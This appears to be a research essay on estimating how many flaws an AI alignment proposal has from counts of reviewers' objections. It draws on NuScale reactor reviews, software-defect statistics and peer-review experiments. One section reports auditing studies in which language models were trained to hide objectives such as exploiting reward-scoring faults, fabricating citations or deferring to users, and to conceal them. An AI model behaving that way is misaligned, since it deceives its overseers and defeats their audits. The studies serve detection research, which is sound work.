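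NuScale also received far fewer questions per million dollars than the ESBWR, which received 94. NuScale was paying about $2 million a month in fees, or roughly $21 million by mid-November 2017, which works out at about 53 questions per million dollars. The costs for the older designs include discussions before the application, and adding the $12 million NuScale paid for these lowers its rate to about 34. Some of the difference could be due to the design, since NuScale's reactor has about a third as many safety systems as a large one.

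The Nuclear Energy Institute found that the lower number of RAIs had not made the review any cheaper. This is what one would expect if reviewers were still pursuing many of the same doubts by other means. If the staff have 3,000 doubts about a design and settle a third of them in audits, they will send 2,000 RAIs instead of 3,000, even though the design and their opinion of it are the same.

### NuScale's 29 hardest problems

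Unlike most large reactors, NuScale's has up to 12 small modules in a shared pool of water, uses heat instead of pumps to drive the cooling water around each module, and needs no emergency diesel generators. NuScale said in a press release that it had received far fewer RAIs than other applicants, even though a regulator would be expected to have many questions about so many new features. The figure of 1,111 is incomplete, since the main phase for questions lasted until April 2018 and some arrived later that year.

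Even a complete total would depend on what one counted. In the NRC's (2019) list of questions, a single letter contains six questions about how NuScale had classified its systems. If an answer didn't resolve a question, the staff closed it as "unresolved" and sent a follow-up, so one problem could add several questions. Another NRC index repeats a question whenever NuScale revised or supplemented its answer, and one question about burst pipes takes up seven rows.

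The NRC and NuScale kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues", which mattered much more than most of these questions. Some of the issues arose because the design was incomplete or NRC staff lacked the information to judge its safety. If each issue had corresponded to one RAI, the 29 would have made up less than 3% of the questions asked by November 2017.

NuScale changed the design substantially during the review, partly to finish it and partly in response to the staff's concerns. The 2022 NRC report gives these examples:

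- NuScale tested and redesigned the valves of the emergency cooling system, including a part meant to stop them from opening at the wrong time.
- It changed the design to deal with the way the containment vessel would respond in certain accidents.
- Emergency cooling could redistribute boron, which is dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons, and so allow the nuclear chain reaction to restart.
- The flow of water and steam through the steam generator tubes could become unstable.
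- A system for monitoring combustible gas might leak outside the containment vessel.
- NuScale also changed the conditions that trigger an automatic shutdown, and had to repeat several accident analyses.

The NRC (2023) certified NuScale's design but left three issues open in the certification rule for any company that wants to build the plant to resolve. One is that NuScale calculated radiation doses as if a shield wall were solid, although large pipes and ducts pass through it. Another is a possible leak from the gas monitoring system, which might expose people to too much radiation or make it unsafe for workers to close the valve.

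The third issue is the instability in the steam generators. In an early version of the application, NuScale stated that devices at the tube inlets would prevent the flow from oscillating. In later versions, it claimed only that the devices would reduce the oscillations or make them less likely. The staff had relied on the earlier, stronger statements in their safety evaluation. NuScale had tested the devices only in steady forward flow, so it had not shown that they would survive an oscillating or reversed flow. If they broke, they could damage several tubes and interfere with the reactor's emergency cooling systems.

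The staff noticed these gaps only after December 2019, when they completed a version of their safety report that the NRC's schedule describes as having "no open items". An observer who tracked the number of open items would have seen it reach zero while a serious problem remained. The review had paid specialists, formal deadlines and a record of every question.

### A second version of the design

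NuScale then applied for approval of the US460, a version with up to six modules, each producing 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. The NRC approved it in May 2025. Utility Dive reported that the technical review took less than two years, compared with more than three and a half for the original. In an NRC transcript, the agency's committee of outside advisers mentions ten "high-impact technical issues", compared with 29 highly challenging issues in the earlier review.

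The two lists may not use the same threshold, so 29 and 10 are not strictly comparable. Still, the revised version of a familiar design probably did have fewer major problems, because NuScale had already worked through many of them. A fall like this is what one hopes to see when revisions improve a design.

But several other things changed too. The advisory committee and the staff concentrated on the differences between the two designs, so they had less to question. The staff also sorted equipment into four classes by safety significance and examined the least important class mainly to check that its failure wouldn't affect safety functions, according to the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*. Besides the RAIs, the NRC's safety report on the US460 has an index of audit questions, which a count of RAIs would miss.

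Some criticism arrived before the formal review started. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NRC comments on NuScale’s draft application for SMR design* (2022) reports that the NRC identified several "challenging and/or significant issues" in a draft. According to the NRC, similar early assessments led other applicants to improve their applications before submitting them. If the staff had first seen the design at the formal stage, they might have raised the same objections as RAIs.

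The White House was also pressing the NRC to work faster, according to *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design* (Camacho, 2025). In addition, the US460 received a standard design approval rather than a certification. Power Magazine explains that this approval is less final and that the NRC can reopen the issues later, so reviewers may have had less reason to settle everything at once. The drop from 29 to 10 is therefore some evidence of a better design, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the new ways of reviewing.

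### Defects found after release

The NRC's figures describe criticism before a design goes into use. Software security provides evidence about flaws found afterwards, when people can search a finished product for years. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) used a public database of vulnerabilities to examine whether the supply shrinks as people find and fix them. He found no clear evidence that discoveries became rarer as software aged.

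Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*. They studied fifteen releases, spanning seven and a half years, of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. About 61% of the code in the latest release was older than the first release studied and had not changed since. They traced each reported vulnerability to the release that introduced it and found that 62% were already in the first release studied. There was strong statistical evidence that people reported these old vulnerabilities less often over time. But the decline was slow, and the old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

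Neither study measured how hard people were searching, so both results are difficult to interpret. Suppose a program starts with 40 vulnerabilities, each researcher-year has a 1% chance of finding any given one, and the developers fix whatever researchers find. If researchers put in 20, 25 and then 33 researcher-years over three successive years, they will find about seven vulnerabilities each year. The discovery rate will look flat even though more than half of the vulnerabilities are gone by the end. Rescorla's result is therefore compatible with software that was improving. The decline in discoveries in OpenBSD could mean that few old vulnerabilities were left, or that people had lost interest in the old code.

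Ozment and Schechter's result shows that carefully maintained code can still produce a steady flow of new reports when it is years old. Users who waited for the reports to stop before trusting OpenBSD would have waited a very long time.

### How far the comparison carries over to alignment

An RAI may be only a request for clarification, which is not an objection. The NuScale list includes questions about the local climate and the classification of equipment, which are not objections to the reactor. The number of RAIs therefore doesn't show that a sound alignment proposal should draw thousands of objections. The 29 challenging issues are closer to objections, but even some of those arose from missing information.

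Reactor reviewers also apply written rules. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC has said does not mean zero risk, and the staff follow a review plan that lists what to check in each part of the plant. A reviewer can therefore accept an answer and close the question. Critics of an alignment proposal have no such agreed standard, so a disagreement can continue as long as anyone is interested.

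The difference is smaller than it looks, because the written rules still leave room for judgement. Many NRC requirements apply to "credible" events, and NuScale complained that nobody had defined the term, that reviewers interpreted it differently, and that they sometimes spent time on extremely unlikely events. The NRC replied that a general definition could prevent applicants from proposing their own reasonable methods. Reviewers could likewise disagree about which failure stories are "plausible" in Christiano's sense.

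Reactor designers can also learn from plants that already exist. The APR1400, for example, resembles reactors that have run for years, so reviewers know a lot about how it could fail. NuScale's new valves had no such history, and they caused some of the hardest problems in its review. Alignment proposals for AI systems more capable than today's are more like the valves, because experiments on current models can reveal some flaws but can't show how a method performs on systems that don't exist yet.

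In other respects, the NRC's counts should be easier to interpret than alignment's. The agency assigns reviewers to every design it accepts, so a reactor doesn't need to be fashionable to get attention. Applicants pay for the work, and the bills are a record of effort. NuScale put the first phase of its review at 115,000 hours, or about 57 years of full-time work. To match that, about a tenth of the 604 researchers on McAleese's list of alignment and safety organisations would have to spend a year on a single proposal. If the counts for certified reactors still differ so widely under these conditions, we should expect the counts for sound alignment proposals to vary at least as much, because their reviewers choose what to read.

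Any study of mature designs also has a selection effect. People call a design mature because it survived, so its record shows how much criticism a successful design can attract. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the corresponding figure for designs that failed, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's table includes no designs that the NRC rejected.

The nearest substitutes are the two designs that the NRC had not certified, the U.S. EPR and the US-APWR, which also drew the most questions. Both of them and three of the five certified designs drew more than 5,000, for a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Taken at face value, this ratio would raise the probability that a design would fail from 50% to about 63%. But seven designs are far too few to establish a ratio, and a suspended review does not show that a reactor was unsafe. These two were also the last of the seven submitted,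 and every design after System 80+ drew more questions than the one before it, so their high counts may just reflect when the NRC reviewed them.

A base rate for alignment would need to cover proposals that failed when tried as well as ones that worked. It would also need to count only the objections made before the outcome was known. Once a method has failed in public, people have a new reason to write about its flaws, so counting those later objections would make failure look much easier to predict than it was.

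## Correcting for effort and estimating the flaws not yet found

Several methods use a count of objections to estimate how many flaws a proposal has. The easiest needs only a record of how long people spent reviewing. Others need reviewers who work separately and report everything they find, or a document in which somebody has planted known mistakes. Most of these methods come from ecology and software testing, where people often have to estimate how many animals or bugs they have missed.

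### Dividing by effort

The simplest way to correct for effort is to divide the number of flaws reviewers found in each period by the researcher-years they spent looking. In the earlier two-year example, reviewers found 7.3 flaws in 20 researcher-years when the proposal had 40 flaws, and 9.0 in 60 researcher-years when it had 20. The rate fell from 0.36 to 0.15 flaws per researcher-year, a drop of 59%, although the number of flaws in the proposal had fallen by only 50%.

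Dividing the number of flaws found by the effort spent overcorrects, because each additional researcher-year of review turns up fewer new flaws. Without any repairs, 60 researcher-years would have turned up 18 of the 40 flaws, or 0.30 per researcher-year. Tripling the effort would have lowered the rate by 17% even though the proposal had not changed.

Dividing published objections by effort introduces a different error. Reviewers in the example published half their finds in the first year and 80% in the later year, so published objections per researcher-year fell 34%, from 0.18 to 0.12. An observer using published objections would therefore underestimate the improvement.

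The formula behind the example can be turned round to give the number of flaws directly:

F = published objections / (p × (1 − e^(−bE)))

This correction removes both errors, but only if we know p and b. Here p is the share of their findings that reviewers publish, and b is the chance that a researcher finds any given flaw in one year of work. The table shows the results when the estimate of p is right but the estimate of b is wrong. The true value of b is 0.01.

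| Assumed b | Estimated flaws, year one | Estimated flaws, later year | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 76 | 35 | −54% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| 0.02 | 22 | 13 | −41% |

If b is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated number of flaws is wrong by nearly as much, but the estimated trend changes by less than ten percentage points. An error in p can distort the trend more. Someone who had the right b but wrongly assumed that p had stayed at 0.5 would estimate 32 flaws in the later year, a fall of only 20%.

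Real test data show how steep the diminishing returns can be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed failures from testing a command and control system. They used a model to estimate the average time to the next failure, which was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system about 3.6 times as reliable.

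Easy faults tend to turn up first, and Böhme and Falk argued much the same about fuzzers. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. If alignment flaws vary as much in how easy they are to find, finds per researcher-year will fall much faster than the number of flaws remaining, even if effort stays constant.

### Fixing the effort in advance

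Keeping review effort constant removes the need to correct for it. In a fixed-budget review, an organiser gives every version of a proposal the same number of equally skilled reviewers, the same hours and the same rule about what to report. If reviewers must hand in everything they find, no objection goes uncounted because it wasn't published, and the organiser can compare the counts directly.

Suppose each version gets 20 researcher-years. Reviewers will find an average of 7.3 flaws in a version with 40 flaws and 3.6 in a version with 20. This gives the correct ratio without anyone needing to know b. But by chance, the better version would still draw at least as many objections as the worse one in about 15% of such comparisons. With 80 researcher-years for each version, that would happen less than 1% of the time, but few proposals will ever get that much attention.

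Reviewers who have read the old version may find the leftover flaws faster when they read the new one. New reviewers avoid this problem but may be better or worse than the old ones. An organiser who has both versions can recruit people who have seen neither and randomly assign each person to one of them. If the new version is twice as long, the same budget also leaves half as much time for each page, and the count could fall for that reason alone.

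Some software companies use past averages in a similar way to decide whether to repeat an inspection, in which several people read a document or program for defects before anybody uses it. They compare the number of defects found with the historical average. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, point out that a good document may then get a needless second inspection, while a bad one that inspectors read carelessly may pass. If the company sets upper and lower limits instead, inspectors may be tempted to find an acceptable number of defects whatever the state of the document. Paying reviewers for their hours and setting no target would reduce that temptation.

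We can also estimate F by repeating a fixed-budget review on the same version. Suppose one group finds 10 flaws, and a second group with the same budget that already knows about those 10 finds 8 more. The yield has fallen by a fifth, which suggests that the first group found a fifth of all the flaws, so there were about 50 in total. This method can badly underestimate F if some flaws are much harder to find than others. For the earlier proposal with 20 easy flaws and 20 very hard ones, the first two rounds yield 13.4 and 5.4 flaws, and the same calculation gives a total of 22 instead of 40.

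### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and trapping again. If most of the second catch is already marked, the population is probably small. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture. Each inspector's review corresponds to one round of trapping, and a defect that two inspectors find independently counts as recaptured.

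The inputs are two complete lists of flaws, made by reviewers who have not talked to each other, and somebody to work out which entries match. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B probably finds about half of all flaws. B's 15 would then be half of 30. In general:

estimated flaws = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

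Together they have found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5.

This formula tends to overestimate when the samples are small, and it gives no estimate if the reviewers found no flaws in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, so the estimate becomes 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5. Its standard error, by the usual formula, is 3.4, so anything from zero to about 11 remaining flaws would fit the data.

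The result is also sensitive to mistakes in matching. If A and B described two of their shared flaws so differently that nobody noticed the match, the counted overlap would be 8, the estimated total would be 37.5, and the estimated number of flaws left would rise from 5 to 10.5. This could easily happen in alignment, where people often restate an old objection in new words. False objections can also push the estimate up, because two reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same flaw.

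More seriously, the formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Take the proposal from the section on the number of researchers, whose 40 flaws ranged from easy to nearly impossible to find. Two separate teams found 10.7 each, with 7.8 in common, so they found 13.5 between them. More than 26 flaws remain, but capture-recapture estimates a total of 14.6, which would leave only about one. The teams overlap so much because both found the easy flaws, and the overlap gives almost no information about the hard ones.

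Reviewers who think alike cause the same error. Alignment is a small field, and many of the people in it have read the same posts and learned from the same few senior researchers. If they all look in the same places, they will find the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. Using copies of one AI model as reviewers would probably make this error worse. Reviewers with different specialties can make the estimate too high. If A, a philosopher, finds 20 flaws and B, a machine learning engineer, finds 15, with only 3 in common, the formula gives 100 flaws, even if there are far fewer.

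Published objections are a poor substitute for private lists. Reviewers who notice a flaw that is already in print usually don't write about it again, so most of the overlap between reviewers goes unpublished. Comparing two critics' publications would therefore show hardly any matches, and the resulting estimate of undiscovered flaws would be much too high.

### How well the overlap method worked in software

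The idea reached software engineering in the 1970s, when Basin used two testers and treated the first one's finds as the marked animals. According to Briand and colleagues, Eick and others were the first to apply it to inspections, in the early 1990s. Their inspectors searched a design separately before meeting to discuss it. Nobody knew how many defects the designs had, so Eick's team asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors generally said yes. This is weak evidence, because inspectors don't know about the defects they missed.

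Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, used a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, so they could compare their estimates with the true total. Applying capture-recapture to all the mistakes together gave too low an estimate. They then grouped the mistakes by how many inspectors had found them and made a separate estimate for each group. One way of grouping them reduced the error but still gave too low an estimate, and another gave too high an estimate.

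Briand and colleagues ran a larger test with requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. They used eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects, that had each been read by six to eight software professionals at NASA. Briand's team formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects from the inspectors' lists.

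Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six methods met the team's standard of a typical error of no more than 20% and no wild outliers. With three inspectors, for example, one of the better methods was typically 27% too low. Results improved with four or more inspectors, although some methods still occasionally gave estimates several times too high.

The method they recommend is called the jackknife, and it allows some defects to be easier to find than others. In its simplest form:

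estimated flaws = distinct flaws found + (flaws found by exactly one reviewer) × (k − 1) / k

where k is the number of reviewers. If five reviewers find 25 distinct flaws and only one reviewer found each of 10 of them, the estimate is 25 + 10 × 4/5 = 33. A long list of flaws that only one person noticed is a sign that the group has missed others.

In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found that most evaluations recommended the same jackknife estimator, but that most of the research tested the method and there was little experience of using it in practice. So even in software, where documents have clear specifications, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. For alignment, a low estimate of the remaining flaws should carry little weight, because the method's known errors mostly make estimates too low. A high estimate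 is harder to dismiss if the reviewers have similar backgrounds and somebody has carefully matched their lists of flaws.

### Counting objections that come up only once

The organiser can also use objections reported only once to estimate how likely the next report is to contain a new one. The chance is roughly the number of these objections divided by the total number of reports, so the organiser needs to record every report, including repeats. If 10 of 50 reports raise an objection that no other report raises, the chance is about 20%.

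Of the 50 reports, 10 raise an objection that appears in none of the other 49, so 20% of the reports would have been new to someone who had read the rest. This share is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will raise a new objection. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this kind of estimate to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and test inputs as individual animals. The expected wait for a new species is one divided by the Good-Turing estimate. If the estimate is 20%, someone collecting objections would expect to read about five more reports to find a new objection.

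Böhme also uses an ecologist's formula to predict how many new species a longer search would find. For objections, it can be written as:

new objections in the next m reports = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

Here n is the number of reports so far, f₁ is the number of objections that have come up exactly once, and f₀ is an estimate of the number that nobody has raised yet. Ecologists often estimate f₀ as f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number that have come up exactly twice, and treat the result as a minimum. If 10 objections have come up once and 5 have come up twice, f₀ is 10, and the next 50 reports should contain about six new objections. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample, which here is 100 reports.

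He tested these methods on six programs with AFL, a popular fuzzer, running it for a total of more than eight months. On an image-processing library, he predicted what percentage of the program's statements AFL would reach by a later time. After an hour of fuzzing, he predicted 87.6% by the two-hour mark, which was exactly right. But after ten minutes he predicted 71.7% by the fifteen-minute mark, and the actual figure was 83.3%. AFL builds on inputs that have already found something new, so its progress sometimes comes in jumps that the formula doesn't predict. Human reviewers also build on earlier finds, since one good counterexample often suggests several more.

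The estimate applies only to searchers like those who produced the reports. Böhme compares this limit to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If 50 reports from machine learning engineers give a 20% chance that the next engineer's report describes a new flaw, the chance for an economist's report might be much higher.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when a search has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one, because that error would itself be something new.

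Published objections are no more useful here than they were for capture-recapture. If the 50 reports contain 25 different objections and critics don't publish repeats, each objection will appear once in the literature, and the estimate will be 100% instead of 20%. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge came closer to producing the right data. If the judges had recorded which counterexample defeated each of the 197 entries, dividing the number of counterexamples they used only once by 197 would have estimated the chance that the next entry would need a new one.

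### Planting flaws

All the methods so far infer how much reviewers miss from what they find. We can measure this more directly by planting known flaws and counting how many reviewers find. If they find 4 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, they seem to find 40% of what is there, so the real total is about 12 / 0.4 = 30. The share of planted flaws that reviewers find measures 1 − e^(−bE) in the formula, so we don't need to know b or E.

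In 1972, Mills proposed planting defects in software to estimate the number of real ones. Briand and colleagues report the main criticism, from Musa and others, that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If reviewers find 40% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the real ones, the true total is twice the estimate. This was less of a problem with the NASA documents, because the researchers put back mistakes that people had actually made while writing them or had discovered later in development.

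Medical journals have used planted errors to test peer review. In a 1998 experiment at the *BMJ*, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper, and reviewers commented on an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger experiment with 607 of the journal's reviewers, randomly assigned to different kinds of training or to none. Each of the three test papers had nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article about peer review.

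Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Training made little difference. They most often found the biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who wanted to reject a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

Some reviewers may have noticed more flaws than they wrote down, because a reviewer with one good reason to reject a paper gains little by listing eight more. The 30% is therefore a detection rate multiplied by a reporting rate. To separate the two, an organiser would have to ask reviewers to list every flaw they noticed.

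A group of reviewers finds more errors than one reviewer does, but the gain may be smaller than one would hope if some errors are harder to find than others. If each of five reviewers independently finds 30% of the errors, and all errors are equally easy to find, together they will find 83%. If instead each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any error in the easiest third and a 5% chance of finding any of the others, each still finds 30% on average, but the five together will find only 48%.

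### Planting behaviours in language models

Alignment researchers have started to plant flaws in AI models. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what it was trained to do. The researchers had trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which involved getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With one model and four teams, 75% is a very rough estimate of the detection rate. The teams also can't play again once they know the answer.

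To make the test repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as making up citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in each investigation and then had to make ten guesses. A second AI model checked whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, so this was also a fixed-budget review.

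The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with only an ordinary chat interface. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had another AI model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They taught some models the hidden behaviour through documents that described it and others through conversations that demonstrated it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. The estimated share of hidden behaviours that the agent misses would therefore be about half if measured on the easiest models and nearly four-fifths if measured on the hardest.

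The detection rate also depended on the behaviour and the tool. Using chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17. When it was also given summaries from another automated auditor, it found the deference in 41 attempts but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. The agent seems to have relied on the summaries and explored less for itself. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but in one group of models they raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16. So even one agent with a fixed budget has no single detection rate to use in a formula.

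Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a bad behaviour develops by itself, because narrow training leaves traces that investigators can find. Musa made the same criticism of planted software defects. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, and more capable investigators might do better. The success rates also do not account for false alarms, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

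These experiments measure how well people or agents find bad behaviour in a finished model, and success at that may not carry over to finding flaws in a written proposal. An equivalent test for proposals could give reviewers uncorrected drafts with flaws that the authors have found but not yet published. These would be natural mistakes, so they should be about as hard to find as others of their kind, although authors probably notice the easier ones first.

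### What a period without objections can support

Suppose reviewers look for flaws and find none. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much confidence this can give for software. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and we know nothing else about how reliable it is, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of a further failure-free period as long as the first is therefore 50%, and the chance of one nine times as long is 10%. One requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft allows less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers who start with no knowledge of a program's reliability would need to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that it will run for another billion hours without failure.

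The calculation assumes that the program fails at a constant average rate and that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini also had to choose a way to represent ignorance, but they argue that other reasonable choices would usually give an answer within about a factor of ten of theirs.

For reviews of alignment proposals, it makes sense to measure the quiet period in researcher-years. If reviewers have spent 20 researcher-years without finding a new flaw, there is a 50% chance that they will find none in the next 20. If the field then spends 60 researcher-years on the proposal in a single year, the chance of finding none that year is 20 / 80, or 25%. To be 90% confident that the next 20 researcher-years will reveal no new flaw, we would need 180 quiet ones first.

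More confidence has to come from other evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, people want an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, so they must already believe before testing that the system has roughly that chance. A good record with the same method adds only limited confidence. If a method has worked on all five of its previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works on the next is 6/7, or 86%. This supports Christiano's decision to ask for convincing arguments as well as some years without a plausible failure story, since most of the confidence would have to come from the arguments.

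Repairs make the remaining flaws harder to estimate because a fix can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, only a long run without failures after the fix can rule this out. A proposal revised last month has therefore had only a month of review in its present form, however long people have been reading earlier versions. Even a very long period without new objections would be evidence mainly that reviewers are unlikely to find a flaw soon. It would not settle whether the method would work in an advanced AI system, because review is not much like real use.

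### What could be done for alignment now

Nobody could apply any of these corrections properly to the existing literature, because it doesn't record how many hours people spent reviewing each proposal, including hours when they found no problems, or what share of the problems they found went unpublished. A yearly survey could ask researchers how many weeks they spent examining each proposal, what problems they found and which they wrote up. People would misremember some of this, but even rough answers would be better than assuming that effort and publishing habits never change.

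New reviews could produce much better data at a modest cost. A funder could pay six people to spend a month each reviewing a proposal separately and privately listing every objection. An editor would then match the objections across lists. This would take half a researcher-year, plus the editor's time. Briand and colleagues' results suggest a minimum of four reviewers, so six should be enough. The lists would supply the overlaps for the jackknife and the objections raised by only one reviewer for Good-Turing. If the proposal's authors left in a few flaws that only they knew about, the funder could also measure how many of these the reviewers found. Repeating the review on the next version, with new reviewers and the same budget, would show whether the numbers were falling.

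A month per reviewer might not be enough. In the invented example with 40 flaws and b at 0.01, half a researcher-year would find only 0.2 flaws on average. ARC's contest suggests that people find problems in early sketches far faster than that, so the design is more likely to work for new proposals than for ones that have survived years of criticism. It also helps that reviewers of a new proposal won't already know famous objections to it.

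The editor would also have to decide which objections describe real flaws. Briand and colleagues didn't face this problem, since they knew every defect in their documents in advance. There is no list of known flaws for an alignment proposal, and six reviewers might disagree about whether a particular failure story is even plausible.

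## Weighing objections by kind and severity

Even if every correction in the previous section worked perfectly, the result would only be the number of flaws in a proposal. Suppose one proposal has a hundred flaws, each fixable in an afternoon, while another has a single flaw that can't be fixed without giving up the central idea. The second proposal has the better count even though it will never work.

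The rate of new objections also leaves out old ones. A fatal objection published in 2020 adds nothing to the count for 2026, even if nobody has answered it.

### How often a flaw causes trouble

The previous section mentioned software faults that each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Edward Adams of IBM reported them in a 1984 study, which found that removing such faults hardly improved reliability.

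For example, a hypothetical program might have 90 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years and ten that each cause one every five years. The rare faults together cause 90 / 5,000 = 0.018 failures a year, and the common ones cause 10 / 5 = 2. If programmers remove all 90 rare faults, the fault count falls by 90% but the failure rate falls by less than 1%. Removing one common fault instead would cut the failure rate by about 10%.

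In alignment, the severity of a flaw depends on both how often it causes failures and how much harm they do. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines running the same program, and developers may run many copies of an AI system. If a single failure could be impossible to recover from, a rare flaw might deserve more attention than a common one that wastes people's time.

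### How far the best attack gets

Cryptographers judge a cipher by how close the best attack comes to breaking the full design. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, scrambles data in repeated steps called rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten. By the time the government chose the cipher, researchers had attacks on seven of those rounds that were faster than trying every key. For more than a decade afterwards, they reduced the resources these attacks needed without extending them much beyond seven rounds.

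In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128. It needs about 2^126 operations, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would still take nearly three trillion years. In a list of objections, this attack would appear as a break of the full cipher, but nobody had to stop using AES because of it.

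The conditions an attack requires matter as much as the amount of computation it needs. A 2009 attack on the full version of AES with a 256-bit key takes only about 2^99.5 operations, but it assumes the attacker can get data encrypted under several keys that are related in a particular way. Properly designed systems avoid using keys related in this way.

Reviewers of alignment proposals could record whether an objection defeats the whole proposal or only a simplified version, and what it assumes about the AI, its training and the people supervising it. An objection that applies to current models with ordinary supervisors is more urgent than one that applies only to an AI with unlimited computing power.

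### Whether the same kind of flaw keeps returning

Communications of the ACM's *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* proposes a measure called type recidivism:

type recidivism = reported flaws whose type has been reported before in the project / all reported flaws

Suppose a project receives ten reports in its first year: six integer overflows (numbers too large for the space the program gives them), two flaws in database queries and two in access control. The first report of each type is new and the other seven are repeats, so type recidivism is 70%. A project that also received ten reports, but of eight different types, would score 20%.

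A high score suggests that the developers are patching flaws one at a time without changing the habits or design decisions that cause them. The article proposes similar scores for flaws that recur in the same part of a program or in code by the same author. A project with no reports gets no score because the denominator is zero, which is better than giving a perfect score to software nobody has examined.

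The score tends to rise with the number of reports, even if the developers' habits stay the same. If there are 20 equally common types, ten reports will cover about eight of them on average, for a score of 20%. Forty reports will cover about 17, for a score of 56%. Comparisons should therefore use similar numbers of reports. The score also depends on how finely people divide flaws into types, and trivial and disastrous repeats count equally.

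### Debate in 2018

AI safety via debate is a good proposal to examine in this way because researchers have criticised and revised it for eight years. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI systems should each try to win an argument about a question by making short statements, while a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so training would favour honesty even on questions too hard for the judge.

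One example is counting the prime numbers below a million. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for the lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, her total for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points out which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after about 20 steps they reach a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes.

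But Bob has to know which half contains the error, and for much larger ranges, finding out could take more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues' theoretical result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and they said more refined models were needed.

"AI Safety via Debate" lists ten reasons to worry, including that judges might cling to what they already believe and that the debating systems might lose the ability to expose lies once both had become honest. A tally of published objections would record all ten on the day the proposal appeared, when its only experiment was a simple one on images of handwritten digits.

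### Arguments with hidden errors

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played the debaters and judges. They found several problems and changed the rules to address them. For example, when dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous statements, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to. When debaters could keep returning to the same question, they deducted points from a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

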